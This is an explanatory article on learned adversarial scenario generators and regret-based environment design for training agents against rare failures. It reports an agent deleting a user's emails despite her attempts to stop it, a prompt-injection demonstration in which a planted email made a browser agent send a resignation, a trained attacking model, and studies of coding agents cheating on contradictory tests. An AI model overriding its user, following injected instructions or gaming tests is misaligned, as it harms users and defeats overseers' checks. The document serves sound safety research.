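# Learned adversarial scenario generators for finding and training away agent failures

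## What is a learned scenario generator, and why train one?

A learned scenario generator is a machine-learning model that produces situations for another AI system to act in and is rewarded during training when that system fails. A situation can be a maze layout, a racetrack or the text of an email. Developers use generators to find failures too rare for ordinary testing to find, and then train the system on them. Most research takes one of two approaches. In simulated worlds, researchers usually reward the generator for regret, which is the gap between the best achievable score in a situation and the score of the system under test. With language models, they train one model to write inputs that make another act unsafely.

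A language model working as an office agent might be connected to someone's mailbox and shared drive, where it reads incoming email, carries out routine requests and can delete files. It might nearly always do the job properly but very occasionally delete a folder it should have left alone. In a similar incident in February 2026, an agent running on the open-source software OpenClaw deleted hundreds of emails belonging to Summer Yue, Meta's director of AI alignment, while she tried to stop it, according to the OECD's *Meta AI Director's Emails Deleted by Rogue OpenClaw AI Agent* (2026). The agent had worked well on a test inbox for weeks beforehand, according to The Daily Star's *OpenClaw goes rogue on Meta exec, deletes emails without permission*.

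### How an agent learns from reward

An agent is a system that takes actions in response to what it observes. Its policy is the rule that turns observations into actions, and when the policy is a neural network, the weights determine that rule. An episode is one complete run of a task, for instance from when a request arrives to the office agent's final reply. The return is the total reward the agent collects over the episode. Reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to increase the expected return. It needs only episodes and a score for each, not worked examples of correct behaviour.

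Policy-gradient methods make the adjustment directly. They run the current policy, score the episodes, and shift the weights so that actions from better-than-expected episodes become more probable and actions from worse ones less so. Older methods estimate what to expect with a second network, typically about as large as the policy itself. *DeepSeekMath* (2024) introduced a cheaper alternative, group relative policy optimisation (GRPO), which runs the same task several times and compares each attempt with its own group:

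advantage = (reward − group mean) / group standard deviation

Suppose the office agent attempts one request eight times, earning 1 for doing it properly and 0 for deleting the wrong folder. If seven attempts go well and one does not, the mean is 0.875. The bad attempt gets an advantage of roughly −2.6 and each good one roughly +0.4, so the update strongly discourages the deletion. If all eight go well, every reward equals the mean and every advantage is zero. *DAPO* (2025) points out that such groups contribute no gradient and become more common as training succeeds.

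### The arithmetic of rare failures

If the office agent fails in one episode out of 10,000 (p = 0.0001), the chance that n independent episodes contain no failure is (1 − p)^n. After 10,000 episodes, that chance is still about 37%. It drops to 5% after about 30,000 episodes, which is roughly three divided by the failure rate. By the same rule, a tester who has watched 3,000 episodes without a failure can be 95% confident only that the failure rate is below one in 1,000.

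Rare failures are a bigger problem for training than for testing. A group of eight attempts contains a failure with probability 1 − (1 − p)^8, which is about 0.08%, or one group in 1,250. Even groups of 64, the size used in *DeepSeekMath*, would raise this only to 0.64%. Yin, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Climbing the Hill*, call a group informative when it contains at least one success and at least one failure. *DAPO* keeps sampling and discards the uninformative groups, which keeps the updates useful but still uses up episodes. *Prism-GRPO* (2026) gives the expected number of episodes needed to get one informative group of size G as G / (1 − p^G − (1 − p)^G). For groups of eight, that is about 10,000 episodes at this failure rate, compared with 14 for an agent that fails one time in ten.

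Real rewards are rarely purely pass-or-fail, so the groups would usually still differ in speed or thoroughness. The policy would keep changing because of those differences, but not because of the deletions.

An office agent that deletes the wrong folder once in 10,000 episodes would do so about a hundred times a day if it ran a million episodes daily. Testing may miss a failure this rare. Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, observe that test sets typically hold hundreds to thousands of queries, while deployed language models process billions a day. They forecast the risk at larger scale by measuring how likely each test query is to draw out the bad behaviour, even when no sampled answer shows it, and extrapolating from the riskiest queries to a much larger number of queries. When they extrapolated from 900 queries to 90,000, their forecasts for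 misuse were within a factor of ten of the true risk 86% of the time. Such forecasts can help a developer decide whether to release a model, but training requires actual episodes in which the agent fails.

The traditional way to prepare an agent for unforeseen situations is to vary its training. Domain randomisation does this by drawing training situations at random from a fixed range. In *Domain Randomization for Transferring Deep Neural Networks*, Tobin, Fong and colleagues (2017) trained an object detector entirely on simulated images with random, unrealistic textures, and it located real objects to within 1.5 cm. They reasoned that with enough variation in the simulator, the real world may look like one more variant. For the office agent, the equivalent would be to vary the size of the mailbox, the folder names and the phrasing of requests. This helps the agent cope with more situations,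 but *Understanding Domain Randomization for Sim-to-real Transfer* (2021) describes the method as optimising average performance over the randomised environments, and a situation that comes up once in 10,000 draws barely changes the average. The range also doesn't shift towards the agent's remaining weaknesses as it improves.

### Predicting where an agent will fail

*Rigorous Agent Evaluation* (Uesato, Kumar and colleagues, 2018) showed how much more efficiently a learned search could find failures than random sampling. The DeepMind team used two simulated tasks. In the first, an agent drove a car around a track whose shape varied between episodes, and hitting a wall counted as a failure. In the second, an agent controlled a humanoid body that started in a random standing pose, and falling over counted as a failure.

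Uesato and colleagues needed a predictor that takes a starting situation and returns the probability of failure. The finished agent failed too rarely to train one on. The typical humanoid agent fell once in 110,000 episodes, after a training run of fewer than 300,000. Earlier versions of the same agent had fallen far more often, so they trained the predictor on the episodes already recorded during training, with the stage of training and the amount of random noise in the agent's actions as extra inputs. They left out the earliest stretch, when the agent failed constantly. To search for a failure, they drew 1,000 random tracks (or 10,000 random poses), ran the agent only on the one with the highest predicted risk, and repeated this until the agent failed. Scoring a situation takes very little computation compared with running an episode.

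| Median result over five agents | Random testing | Search with the predictor |
|---|---|---|
| Driving: episodes to first failure | 1,000 | 5 |
| Driving: time | 2.7 hours | 1.1 minutes |
| Humanoid: episodes to first failure | 110,000 | 33 |
| Humanoid: time | 77 hours | 6 minutes |

Even including the predictor's training time, the search was 27 times faster on driving and 61 times faster on the humanoid. Random testing would have needed over 300,000 episodes for a 95% chance of seeing a single humanoid failure, more than the agent's entire training used. Most evaluations are much shorter than training, so an evaluator using random testing would probably have concluded that the agent did not fall.

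The predictor also reduced the number of episodes needed to measure how often an agent fails. Uesato and colleagues oversampled risky starts and then gave each result less weight in proportion to the oversampling, which keeps the estimate unbiased. Getting within a factor of three of the humanoid's true failure rate, with 95% confidence, took 15,000 episodes instead of 510,000. When they compared 50 versions of the humanoid agent from different points in training, random testing found no failures in 36 of them and so could not rank those 36. The failure rate did not fall steadily over training, which they attributed to the agent meeting too few failures in ordinary training to learn to avoid them. On the driving task, they had trained the agent on hand-picked tracks with sharper turns than the test tracks, which cut its failure rate roughly twentyfold.

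This works only if weaker agents fail in ways related to the final one. Uesato and colleagues give an idealised case in which the probability of failure is g(situation) × h(agent), where g measures how hard the situation is and h how fragile the agent is. Data from weak agents can then be used to estimate g, which is enough to rank situations for the strong agent, whatever its h. But the predictor has no data on failures unique to the strong agent. An early office agent that confuses two folders with similar names would give useful warning about its successor. Yue's case looks less promising. According to Windows Central's *Meta's safety director handed OpenClaw AI agents the keys to her emails*, she suspected that her real inbox was so large that it triggered context compaction, in which software compresses an agent's earlier context to make room. Records of short early episodes might not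 include any compaction.

Recent work on language models shows that a trained attacker can succeed, but that its success depends heavily on which models it trains against. Yin and colleagues trained an attacking model directly against GPT-5.6-Terra, an OpenAI model, and it never succeeded. When they trained it first on two weaker models, it succeeded within ten attempts in 45.0% of test cases. When they left out the second weaker model, the rate fell to 1.6%.

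### Generator, target agent and judge

Uesato and colleagues' predictor only selects among situations it is given. This works well for a racetrack, which twelve numbers describe completely, but much less well for email, because very few randomly drawn messages would set off a deletion. A scenario generator writes the message itself. Training one also requires a target agent, which is the agent under test or in training, and a judge, which is a program or model that scores what happened.

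In one round with the office agent, the generator receives a mailbox, a request from the user and the part of the mailbox it may alter, and it writes an email to go there. The target agent then carries out the user's request with that email in the inbox. The judge checks whether the agent reached a failure state, meaning that it deleted, or was about to delete, something it must not. The judge also checks that the scenario was valid. If the email was a genuine instruction from a folder's owner to delete that folder, the agent did nothing wrong by complying, and the generator should receive no reward. Reinforcement learning then shifts the generator towards the kinds of scenario that produced valid failures. The loop only tests the target agent unless the developer also trains it on the scenarios it failed. That makes the loop adversarial training, and the generator faces a harder target in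 the next round.

A generator avoids this problem once it can write scenarios in which the office agent fails half the time. More than 99% of groups of eight attempts then include at least one success and one failure, so nearly every group produces an update relevant to the deletions.

Two folders with nearly the same name and a hurried request can be enough to make an agent fail, even with no attacker involved. But an agent that reads email also reads what strangers send, which exposes it to prompt injection. This is text placed in material an agent reads to make it follow someone else's instructions. OpenAI's *Continuously hardening ChatGPT Atlas against prompt injection attacks* (2025) describes a demonstration in which a user asked a browser agent for an out-of-office reply. The agent came across a planted email in the inbox and sent the user's resignation to the chief executive instead.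 Wallace, Choquette-Choo and colleagues (2026), in *GPT-Red*, call this the indirect form, because the text arrives through third-party content. In the direct form, the user of a system types the attack to override the developer's instructions.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI used the same loop at large scale to train GPT-Red, an attacking model. GPT-Red is allowed to change only a single tool response or a few unprivileged files, and an attack that breaks the rules earns zero reward. The target agent is rewarded both for resisting the attack and for finishing its original task, so it gains little by refusing to do anything. Both models update after each round, an arrangement known as self-play.

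### Fixed test sets and prompted attackers

Two cheaper tools can do part of a learned scenario generator's job. One is a fixed test set, which gives every agent the same items and so makes agents easy to compare, but the items don't change as agents improve. *Mitigating Adaptive Attacks against Reasoning Models with Activation Consistency Training* (2026) contrasts a fixed set of attack patterns with an attacker trained against the defended model, which can show whether the defence works against new patterns. Wallace and colleagues similarly argue that models trained on fixed attack data quickly overfit to its patterns and stay vulnerable to attackers who adapt. OpenAI's *GPT-Red* (2026) reports that the company's latest models had already saturated the commonly used robustness tests by July 2026.

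The other tool is a capable language model prompted to attack the target. It needs no training run, and if it can query the target, it can revise failed attacks. But its weights never change, so anything it discovers has to fit in its context, and methods that refine each attack by search must repeat the search for each new case.

Wallace and colleagues trained GPT-Red from the weights of GPT-5.5 and also ran GPT-5.5 itself as a prompted attacker, which makes the comparison fairly clean. On ten tasks that involved stealing data from a coding agent, the two made similar progress on the easy ones, but GPT-5.5 stalled on the harder ones while GPT-Red kept making progress. On scenarios from a public attack competition, prompted GPT-5.5 roughly matched human attackers when it could not query the target and did much better when it could. GPT-Red did best, succeeding on 84% of scenarios against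 13% for the humans according to OpenAI, though Wallace and colleagues caution that people may still find kinds of attack that GPT-Red would not.

In a smaller experiment, Wallace and colleagues also trained target agents against prompted attackers, prompted attackers that could query the target, and attackers that learned through self-play. The agents trained against self-play attackers became robust fastest and ended up most robust. Because those attackers were learning alongside their targets, the experiment does not separate the benefit of training the attacker from the benefit of having it keep adapting.

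## Why not reward the generator for every failure?

The most direct way to train a scenario generator is to reward it for lowering the target agent's score. When the agent scores r, the generator receives a reward of −r. Researchers call this a minimax generator because it minimises the score the agent is learning to maximise.

Pinto, Davidson and colleagues (2017), in *Robust Adversarial Reinforcement Learning*, used an adversarial generator to make simulated robots more robust. At every time step, the generator pushed on chosen points of the robot's body, such as the foot of a one-legged hopper, while the robot tried to do its task. The two took turns learning, with the other held fixed. Even with nothing pushing them, the best robots trained this way outscored the best conventionally trained ones on two of five tasks and roughly matched them on the rest. They also coped better with changes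 in mass and friction. But Pinto and colleagues had to limit how hard the generator could push. They note that very large forces make learning unstable, and that an unreasonably strong generator can always stop the robot from doing its task.

### The drift towards impossible tasks

A minimax generator gets the most reward when the target agent scores lowest, so it gets the maximum reward for a task that nobody can do. For the office agent, that could be a request to restore a file that no longer exists anywhere. The agent would score zero every time, because nothing it learns can raise the score, and the generator would keep getting the maximum reward.

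The agent meanwhile learns nothing, because a group of attempts that all score zero produces no update. A judge could reject impossible tasks, but determining whether a long task in a realistic mailbox is possible may be as hard as doing it.

*Mitigating Goal Misgeneralization via Minimax Regret* (Abdel Sadek, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2025) measured this drift in mazes where a simulated mouse looks for cheese. Its minimax adversaries stored the mazes where the mouse scored worst and trained it on those. Walls cut the mouse off from the cheese in about 18% of randomly drawn mazes, but in around 80% of the stored mazes for most of the training mixes tested. The resulting agents were not competent in any kind of maze, probably because they so rarely received a reward to learn from.

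Some current systems still accept the risk of generating unsolvable levels. *COvolve* (2026), which uses language models to write both environments and policies, has a minimax adversary and suggests regret as a possible future remedy.

### Regret and unsupervised environment design

Dennis, Jaques and colleagues (2020), in *Emergent Complexity and Zero-shot Transfer via Unsupervised Environment Design*, proposed paying the generator for regret instead:

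regret = best achievable score − target agent's score

Regret is zero both on impossible tasks, where the best possible agent would do no better, and on tasks the agent has already mastered. The generator gets a reward only when the agent fails and another policy would have succeeded.

Dennis and colleagues treated this idea as part of a more general problem, which they named unsupervised environment design (UED). The developer specifies what the agent can observe, what it can do, how the world responds and what earns reward, but leaves some parameters of the environment, written θ, free. In a maze, these might be the positions of the walls and the goal. Each choice of values gives one complete environment, or level. The parameters can also vary within an episode, as when a generator picks a new force at every time step. For the office agent, the tools and the scoring could be fixed while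 folder names, permissions and incoming emails are free.

UED is the problem of choosing θ automatically to train the agent well. A solution is a rule that maps the agent's current policy to a probability distribution over settings of θ. Domain randomisation is the simplest rule, since it returns the same uniform distribution for every policy. A minimax rule returns the settings with the lowest score, and a regret rule returns the settings with the highest regret. Dennis and colleagues match these three rules, in order, to Laplace's principle of insufficient reason, Abraham Wald's maximin and Leonard Savage's minimax regret, which are older principles for making decisions without known probabilities.

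Suppose the office agent's environment has only three possible settings.

| Task | Best achievable score | Agent's score | Regret | Random choice | Minimax generator | Regret generator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| File an invoice in a clearly named folder | 1.0 | 0.9 | 0.1 | one time in three | never | never |
| Restore a file that no longer exists | 0 | 0 | 0 | one time in three | always | never |
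| Delete old drafts when two folders have nearly the same name | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.7 | one time in three | never | always |

Random choice spends a third of its episodes on the missing file, which teaches the agent nothing, and another third on the invoices, which the agent has nearly mastered. The regret generator starts with the confusing folders. If training there raises the agent's score to 0.85, the regret falls to 0.05 and the generator switches to the invoices, where the agent can still gain 0.1. The minimax generator keeps choosing the missing file however good the agent becomes.

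Removing strictly impossible tasks would not fix the minimax generator. Suppose the missing-file task is removed and a fourth task is added, transcribing a badly damaged scan, on which the best possible score is 0.15 and the agent gets 0.1. The minimax generator would choose the scan over the folders because the agent's score is lower on the scan (0.1) than on the folders (0.2). But the agent could gain only 0.05 on the scan, compared with 0.7 on the folders.

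### How PAIRED estimates regret

In practice, nobody knows the best achievable score for most tasks. Dennis and colleagues' algorithm, Protagonist Antagonist Induced Regret Environment Design (PAIRED), uses a second agent's score instead. The target agent is called the protagonist, and the second agent, called the antagonist, learns the same task alongside it. Despite its name, the antagonist never interferes with the protagonist and is there to show that a task can be done.

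One round of training goes as follows:

1. The generator chooses the free parameters. In the maze experiments it places the agent, then the goal, then up to 50 walls, one at a time.
2. The protagonist and the antagonist each attempt the resulting environment several times, separately.
3. The algorithm estimates regret as the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average score.
4. The generator and the antagonist receive this estimate as their reward, and the protagonist receives its negative. Reinforcement learning then updates all three.

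If the antagonist scores 0.4, 0.9, 0.7 and 0.6 on the confusing folders and the protagonist scores 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.2, the estimate is the antagonist's best score minus the protagonist's average, or 0.9 − 0.2 = 0.7. On the missing file, both agents score zero every time, so the generator earns nothing. Dennis and colleagues found that this comparison gave a less noisy reward than comparing single attempts.

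The protagonist cannot affect the antagonist's score, so it can lower regret only by raising its own score. Both agents can therefore train on the environment's ordinary reward, while only the generator is rewarded for regret. *Replay-Guided Adversarial Environment Design* (Jiang, Dennis and colleagues, 2021) later described PAIRED this way. Dennis and colleagues tried training the agents on regret and on ordinary reward. Agents trained on ordinary reward learned to solve longer mazes, perhaps because regret also depends on the other agent's luck, which neither agent can observe.

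Regret also tends to put tasks in a useful order, from easier to harder. In the maze experiments, an agent scored 1 − 0.9 × (steps taken / steps allowed) for reaching the goal and nothing for failing. An antagonist that used 10% of the allowed steps therefore scored 0.91, while one that used 80% scored 0.28. If the protagonist failed both mazes, the generator earned more from the easier one. The generator thus earns the most from the easiest maze that the protagonist cannot yet solve, and has to find harder mazes as the protagonist improves.

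Rewarding regret steers the generator away from impossible mazes only if it finds some solvable ones at the start. Dennis and colleagues also tried a generator that moved through the grid square by square, deciding what to put in each. Agents trained with it learned to solve mazes with an average path length of about 2, compared with about 15 for the usual design. The researchers suspect that an untrained generator of this kind builds mostly impossible mazes. Both agents fail on those, so regret is always zero and the generator would have no signal to learn from.

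### When minimax regret guarantees success

A minimax regret policy minimizes its largest regret across all settings of the environment. Dennis and colleagues prove that such a policy succeeds wherever success is possible, under three conditions. Every score must count clearly as a success or a failure. The gap between the worst success and the best failure must be wider than the spread of scores within either group. And a single policy must exist that succeeds in every setting where any policy can.

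The all-round policy succeeds in every solvable setting, so it can fall short of the best policy there only by the spread among successes. In an unsolvable setting every policy fails, so it can fall short only by the spread among failures. Both spreads are smaller than the gap between successes and failures, so its regret is always smaller than that gap. A policy that fails a solvable setting has a regret of at least the gap, so it cannot have the smallest worst-case regret.

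Neither of the other two rules has this property. Dennis and colleagues give an example with five settings in which a score of 75 or more counts as success. One policy scores 75 in all five. Each of five other policies scores 100 in four settings and 0 in the remaining one, which is different for each policy. Averaging favours these five policies, by 80 to 75, although each fails in one setting. Their worst-case regret is 100, against 25 for the first policy. In another example, one policy scores 100 in a solvable setting and −1 in an impossible one, while a second policy scores 0 in both. Maximin selects the second policy because its worst score is 0 rather than −1. An office agent selected by maximin might refuse every request to avoid a small penalty on an impossible one.

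The most fragile assumption is that one policy can succeed everywhere. Suppose two users send the office agent the same request to delete "the old drafts" but mean different folders, and the agent can't find out which by looking or asking. Whatever it does, it will sometimes be wrong. Beukman, Coward and colleagues (2024), in *Refining Minimax Regret for Unsupervised Environment Design*, study the same problem in mazes. Two T-shaped corridors look identical but have their goals on opposite sides, with a reward of 1 for the correct turn and −1 for the wrong one. An agent can do no better than guess, so its regret is 1. Ordinary mazes in the same environment have a regret of at most 0.9, so the generator keeps producing the corridors, where the agent has nothing left to learn, and produces too few of the mazes the agent could still master. Beukman and colleagues' remedy is to hold the agent's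 behaviour fixed in the settings already dealt with, then run the regret game again on the rest. This clearly outperformed standard regret-based methods where much of the regret was irreducible.

### Does PAIRED find such a policy?

Dennis and colleagues' other main theorem gives two conditions that, together, ensure the protagonist achieves this ideal and plays a minimax regret policy. The first is that the protagonist, antagonist and generator are in a Nash equilibrium, meaning that none of them could earn more by changing only its own strategy. The second is that the antagonist and generator are jointly making their best possible response to the protagonist.

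The proof treats the antagonist and generator as one player, whose reward is the regret. The protagonist's reward is the negative of the regret, so this is a two-player zero-sum game. By the minimax theorem, a player's equilibrium strategy in such a game minimises its loss against a best-responding opponent. The protagonist's loss is the regret, and its opponent chooses both the setting and the policy to compare against. At equilibrium, the protagonist therefore minimises its maximum regret.

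The proof doesn't show that training will reach an equilibrium. Monette, Letcher and colleagues argue in *An Optimisation Framework for Unsupervised Environment Design* (2025) that it probably won't when the players are neural networks, and that the minimax theorem doesn't apply to such networks anyway. They instead drop the neural generator and learn how often to train on each level in a fixed set, with a bonus for spreading training widely across the levels. They prove that a version of this method converges to a point where neither side can gain from a small adjustment. The method beat earlier ones on two of three benchmarks, although those runs relaxed some of their proof's assumptions because this improved performance.

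The requirement of a joint best response also matters because, without it, both agents can keep the same weakness. Suppose neither office agent knows how to recover a file from the archive. The generator gains nothing by setting archive tasks, because both agents would fail them, and the antagonist has no reason to learn to use the archive while no task calls for it. Neither can do better by changing alone, so the equilibrium holds and the protagonist never learns the skill. Without the joint condition, Dennis and colleagues can prove only that the protagonist does at least as well as the antagonist in every setting, a guarantee that two equally incompetent agents would satisfy.

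Two variants break the partnership between the generator and the antagonist by letting whichever agent scores best serve as the antagonist. Both solved some of the difficult mazes but did worse than the original method.

The generator may also learn to favour the antagonist. *AI Finds A Way* (2026) reports that the generator in PAIRED appeared to tell the two agents apart, applying stronger forces to the protagonist while making the task easier for the antagonist. The researchers did not fully establish how it did so. This could not happen in the published robot experiment, where the generator chooses forces without observing the robot and both agents receive the same ones. But even under identical conditions, the generator still has an incentive to choose scenarios that suit the antagonist. In a car-racing environment, Jiang and colleagues found that PAIRED often settled on simple tracks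 that happened to suit the antagonist, so the protagonist met few difficult corners in training. Methods that replayed earlier high-regret tracks produced better drivers.

### The 2020 experiments

Dennis and colleagues trained small neural networks to find a goal in a 13-by-13 grid while seeing only a five-by-five patch at a time. They compared PAIRED with domain randomisation and with a minimax generator, which they made by removing the antagonist. The mazes, and the paths the agents could solve, kept getting longer during training only under PAIRED. They then tested the agents on unseen layouts designed by people. They ran each method with five random seeds and gave each resulting agent ten trials per layout.

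| Test layout | PAIRED | Minimax | Domain randomisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labyrinth | 40% solved | 10% | 0% |
| Maze | 18% solved | 0% | 0% |

On easier layouts, such as a grid with a few scattered walls, the methods' results were much closer. Each percentage in the table comes from 50 trials, but with only five trained agents per method, so the exact figures are uncertain. The results are good evidence that regret beat the alternatives in this setting, but PAIRED still failed most of the time on both layouts, so they are weak evidence that regret makes agents reliable.

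The other experiment used Pinto and colleagues' one-legged hopper. The generator could twist the robot's joints, and the limit on its strength rose from 10% of the robot's own to 100% over 300 rounds of training. Once the limit reached 100%, the minimax generator drove the robot's reward to zero and kept it there for the rest of training. The regret generator had the same strength but kept the task feasible, and the robots trained against it coped better when the test conditions changed. Pinto and colleagues had already got good results from minimax training with limited forces, so the main advantage of regret here is that nobody has to find the right limit by hand.

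Researchers have since taken the idea beyond mazes and robots. *Adversarial Environment Generation for Learning to Navigate the Web* (2021) used a variant of PAIRED to build increasingly complicated websites for web-browsing agents. *SPADE* (2026) applied the idea to language models, replacing the antagonist with a copy of the agent that receives a hint.

### Does high regret mean high risk?

Regret is appealing for safety because it is high in the rare situations where an agent behaves badly but could have behaved well. Abdel Sadek and colleagues tested this on agents that learn the wrong goal. In their maze task, a mouse had to find cheese that was nearly always in the top-left corner during training, so heading for the corner worked almost as well as looking for the cheese. Agents trained with domain randomisation learned to look for the cheese only when it was outside the corner in around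 10% of mazes. All the regret-based methods learned to do so when that share was 1%, because they identified those mazes and trained on them more often. In a harder environment with keys and chests, however, one regret-based method did worse than domain randomisation because it estimated regret poorly.

A more basic limitation is that regret ignores situations in which every policy scores equally badly, even though some ways of failing are much worse than others. Suppose a user asks the office agent to send a signed contract by noon, but nobody has signed it. The agent could explain the problem or forge the signature. If the judge gives 0 in both cases because no genuine contract was sent, regret is zero and the generator earns nothing for producing the scenario. If the judge gives 1 for anything that looks signed, the honest agent has a regret of 1, and training will push it towards forgery.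 The scenario becomes useful only if the judge gives 1 for explaining the problem and 0 for forging, which makes the task possible to do well and gives the forger a regret of 1.

Coding agents do meet tasks like this. *ImpossibleBench* (Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini, 2025) altered programming tasks so that the tests contradicted the written specification, and told agents to follow the specification. An agent could then pass only by cheating. On one set of realistic software tasks, OpenAI's GPT-5 passed 54% of the time. Its rate fell to 9% when it could stop and flag the task for a person instead, though the same option helped Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.1 much less.

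How often an agent cheats on such tasks varies between models and can depend on a single sentence in its instructions. In *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026), 7% of agents running OpenAI's gpt-5.6-luna cheated when working alone on problems with a faulty test, and Claude Opus 5.5 followed the rule in every case. When the instructions added that code passing the visible tests is accepted, 30 of 68 lone gpt-5.6-luna agents cheated. A scenario generator might well find such a sentence, but rewarding it for regret would encourage that search only if honest reporting scored higher than cheating.

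This dependence on the reward function also applies to tasks that the agent can do. Suppose the office agent answers a request perfectly but also deletes a folder it should have left alone. If the judge scores only the answer, the agent's regret is zero, and the generator gets no reward for exposing the failure that the developer most needs to see. If the judge deducts 0.05 for the deletion, the generator still gets more reward from the invoice task in the worked example, where the regret is 0.1. Training will favor the deletion task only if the judge deducts more for the deletion than the agent loses through ordinary clumsiness on other tasks. Abdel Sadek and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes a reliable reward signal in the rare situations that reveal a wrong goal, and that in practice these are where a reward function may be misspecified.

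## How is regret estimated, and where does the estimate mislead?

Because the best achievable score is usually unknown, every practical method uses a measurable substitute. PAIRED uses the antagonist's score, which can miss skills that neither agent has. *Improving Regret Approximation for Unsupervised Dynamic Environment Generation* (2026) reports that PAIRED agents did about as well in ordinary mazes as agents trained on random levels, but extremely poorly on hand-designed mazes that could be solved only by using a key. The antagonist probably never learned to use a key, so the generator would have earned little reward for building mazes that required one.

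### Replaying the best random levels

Jiang and colleagues showed that a method without an antagonist or a learned generator could do better. They started from prioritised level replay (PLR), which draws levels at random, scores each one after the agent attempts it, and stores the few thousand with the highest scores. Each new episode uses either a new random level or a stored one. PLR picks a stored level more often if its score is high or if the agent has not attempted it recently.

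The scores come from the agent's own records. Many reinforcement learning agents include a value function, which is a network that predicts at each step how much more reward the agent will collect. Maximum Monte Carlo (MaxMC) compares that prediction with the best return the agent has ever achieved on the level:

MaxMC = average over the episode of (highest return so far − predicted return)

Suppose the office agent once scored 0.9 on the task with two confusingly named folders, and its value function predicts 0.3. MaxMC is then 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6, which is correct if the agent averages 0.3 and 0.9 is the best possible score. But if the agent has never scored above 0.3, MaxMC is zero, even if another agent could score much higher. If the agent now scores 0.9 every time but its value function still predicts 0.5, MaxMC is 0.4 although the true regret is zero.

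The other score, positive value loss, measures how far an episode turned out better than predicted:

δ(t) = reward at step t + γ × prediction at step t+1 − prediction at step t

positive value loss = average over t of max(0, δ(t) + γλ·δ(t+1) + (γλ)²·δ(t+2) + …)

The constants γ and λ lie between 0 and 1 and give later steps less weight. If an agent always fails a level and its value function correctly predicts this, the level scores zero. Jiang and colleagues call this estimate highly biased because it depends on what the current policy achieves rather than on what is possible.

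The robust version of PLR still runs the agent on fresh random levels, but only to estimate their regret, and trains only on stored levels. This gives up training data in exchange for a stronger theoretical guarantee. Suppose the agent trains on high-regret levels a fraction p of the time and on random levels otherwise. At equilibrium, its worst-case regret exceeds the lowest possible by at most 2 × (range of the agent's possible scores) × (1 − p). If scores run from 0 to 1 and half the training is on random levels, that limit is 1, so it guarantees nothing. The limit falls to zero when the agent never trains on random levels. The proof assumes that training reaches an equilibrium and that the estimates match true regret, and neither is assured in practice.

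The experiments still supported the change. Jiang and colleagues trained agents on mazes with up to 25 walls and on random racetracks, with ten runs per method. They then tested the agents on eight unseen types of maze and on copies of 20 Formula One tracks.

| Training method | Mean score on test mazes (maximum 1) | Mean score on Formula One tracks |
|---|---|---|
| Random levels | 0.4 | 341 |
| PAIRED | 0.2 | 19 |
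| PLR | 0.5 | 408 |
| Robust PLR | 0.6 | 534 |

Robust PLR achieved this with half as many updates as PLR. PAIRED did worse than random levels on both tests, which seems to contradict the 2020 maze results. One likely reason is that Dennis and colleagues allowed PAIRED 50 walls but their random baseline only 25. When Jiang and colleagues gave both methods 50, PAIRED did worse. Agents trained on random 50-wall mazes eventually reached solve rates near 100% on most test mazes, so other methods had little room to do better in this setting.

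### Editing levels instead of redrawing them

Random drawing cannot build on a good level once it has found one. *Evolving Curricula with Regret-Based Environment Design* (Parker-Holder, Jiang and colleagues, 2022) introduced a method called ACCEL to do this. ACCEL makes small random edits to a stored level the agent has just trained on, runs the agent on the edited level, and stores that level if its positive value loss is high. In the maze experiments it began with empty rooms, and the edits added or removed walls or moved the goal. For the office agent, an edit might change one letter in a folder name or add another email to the inbox.

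ACCEL relies on small edits changing regret only slightly, so that an edited high-regret level usually still has high regret. A single edit can sometimes change regret sharply, for instance by walling off the goal, but ACCEL scores every edited level before storing it.

After training on small mazes, ACCEL agents solved 53% of mazes on a 51-by-51 grid, compared with 25% for robust PLR. Agents trained with PAIRED, minimax or random levels failed. On rough terrain, a simulated two-legged robot trained with ACCEL reached about 75% of the best possible score, almost three times robust PLR's result. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that most random terrain was useless for learning, and that agents facing it may have learned to avoid falling over rather than to walk. Starting from easy terrain was an important part of ACCEL's advantage, but they acknowledge that some problems have no obvious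 easy version. In a separate test on extremely difficult terrain, ACCEL agents completed only 12% of courses, compared with 1% for robust PLR.

### Do the scores track regret?

Better results do not show that the scores were measuring regret. In *No Regrets*, Rutherford, Beukman and colleagues (2024) tested directly whether they do, using a simulated robot that steers around obstacles with laser range readings. They took an agent trained with PLR and assembled 2,500 levels, spread evenly from never solved to always solved. MaxMC did not correlate with whether the agent could still learn from a level, and correlated slightly with how often the agent already succeeded. Positive value loss did a little better, but it also gave high scores to many levels the agent had mastered.

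The levels stored during training showed the same problem. On average, agents already succeeded in 84–85% of attempts on the levels PLR had stored and 94–97% on those ACCEL had stored. Rutherford and colleagues suspect that the value function causes this. The robot sees only part of its surroundings, so its value function predicts poorly, and a poor prediction can look like regret even on a level it solves every time.

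One proposed score, learnability, needs no value function. If an agent succeeds on a level with probability p, the level's learnability is p(1 − p). On a solvable level that scores 1 for success and 0 for failure, regret is 1 − p, so learnability is regret multiplied by the chance of success. Multiplying by the chance of success makes sense because an agent learns little from a level on which it never earns a reward.

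| Successes in eight attempts | Estimated regret, if the task is possible | Learnability |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 0.875 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 8 | 0 | 0 |

Learnability doesn't require an estimate of the best achievable score, because a single success proves that a task is possible. Its drawback is that a task the agent never solves gets zero, whether it is impossible or merely too hard for now. Learnability is also the variance of a pass-or-fail result, so it is zero for exactly the groups of attempts that produce no update in GRPO.

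Rutherford and colleagues used this score in a method called Sampling for Learnability. It periodically runs the agent on thousands of random levels and trains on the most learnable ones, which had an average success rate of 59% and an average learnability of 0.22. To test robustness, they drew 10,000 random but solvable levels and retested each agent on the ones where it did worst. Their method outperformed PLR and training on random levels in these worst cases, in the robot task, in mazes and in a set of more varied grid-world tasks. In the single-robot task, all methods had similar success rates over the full set of levels, so the improvement was concentrated in the worst cases.

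They also tried scoring levels by true regret, using only levels known to be solvable. In the single-robot task, this matched learnability. When they allowed unsolvable levels, the same score did poorly because it gave those levels the highest priority. Replacing MaxMC with learnability in PLR and ACCEL also improved those methods. These results are good evidence that the problem was in the approximations rather than in the idea of regret, at least for tasks with a clear success or failure.

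### What happens to rare catastrophes

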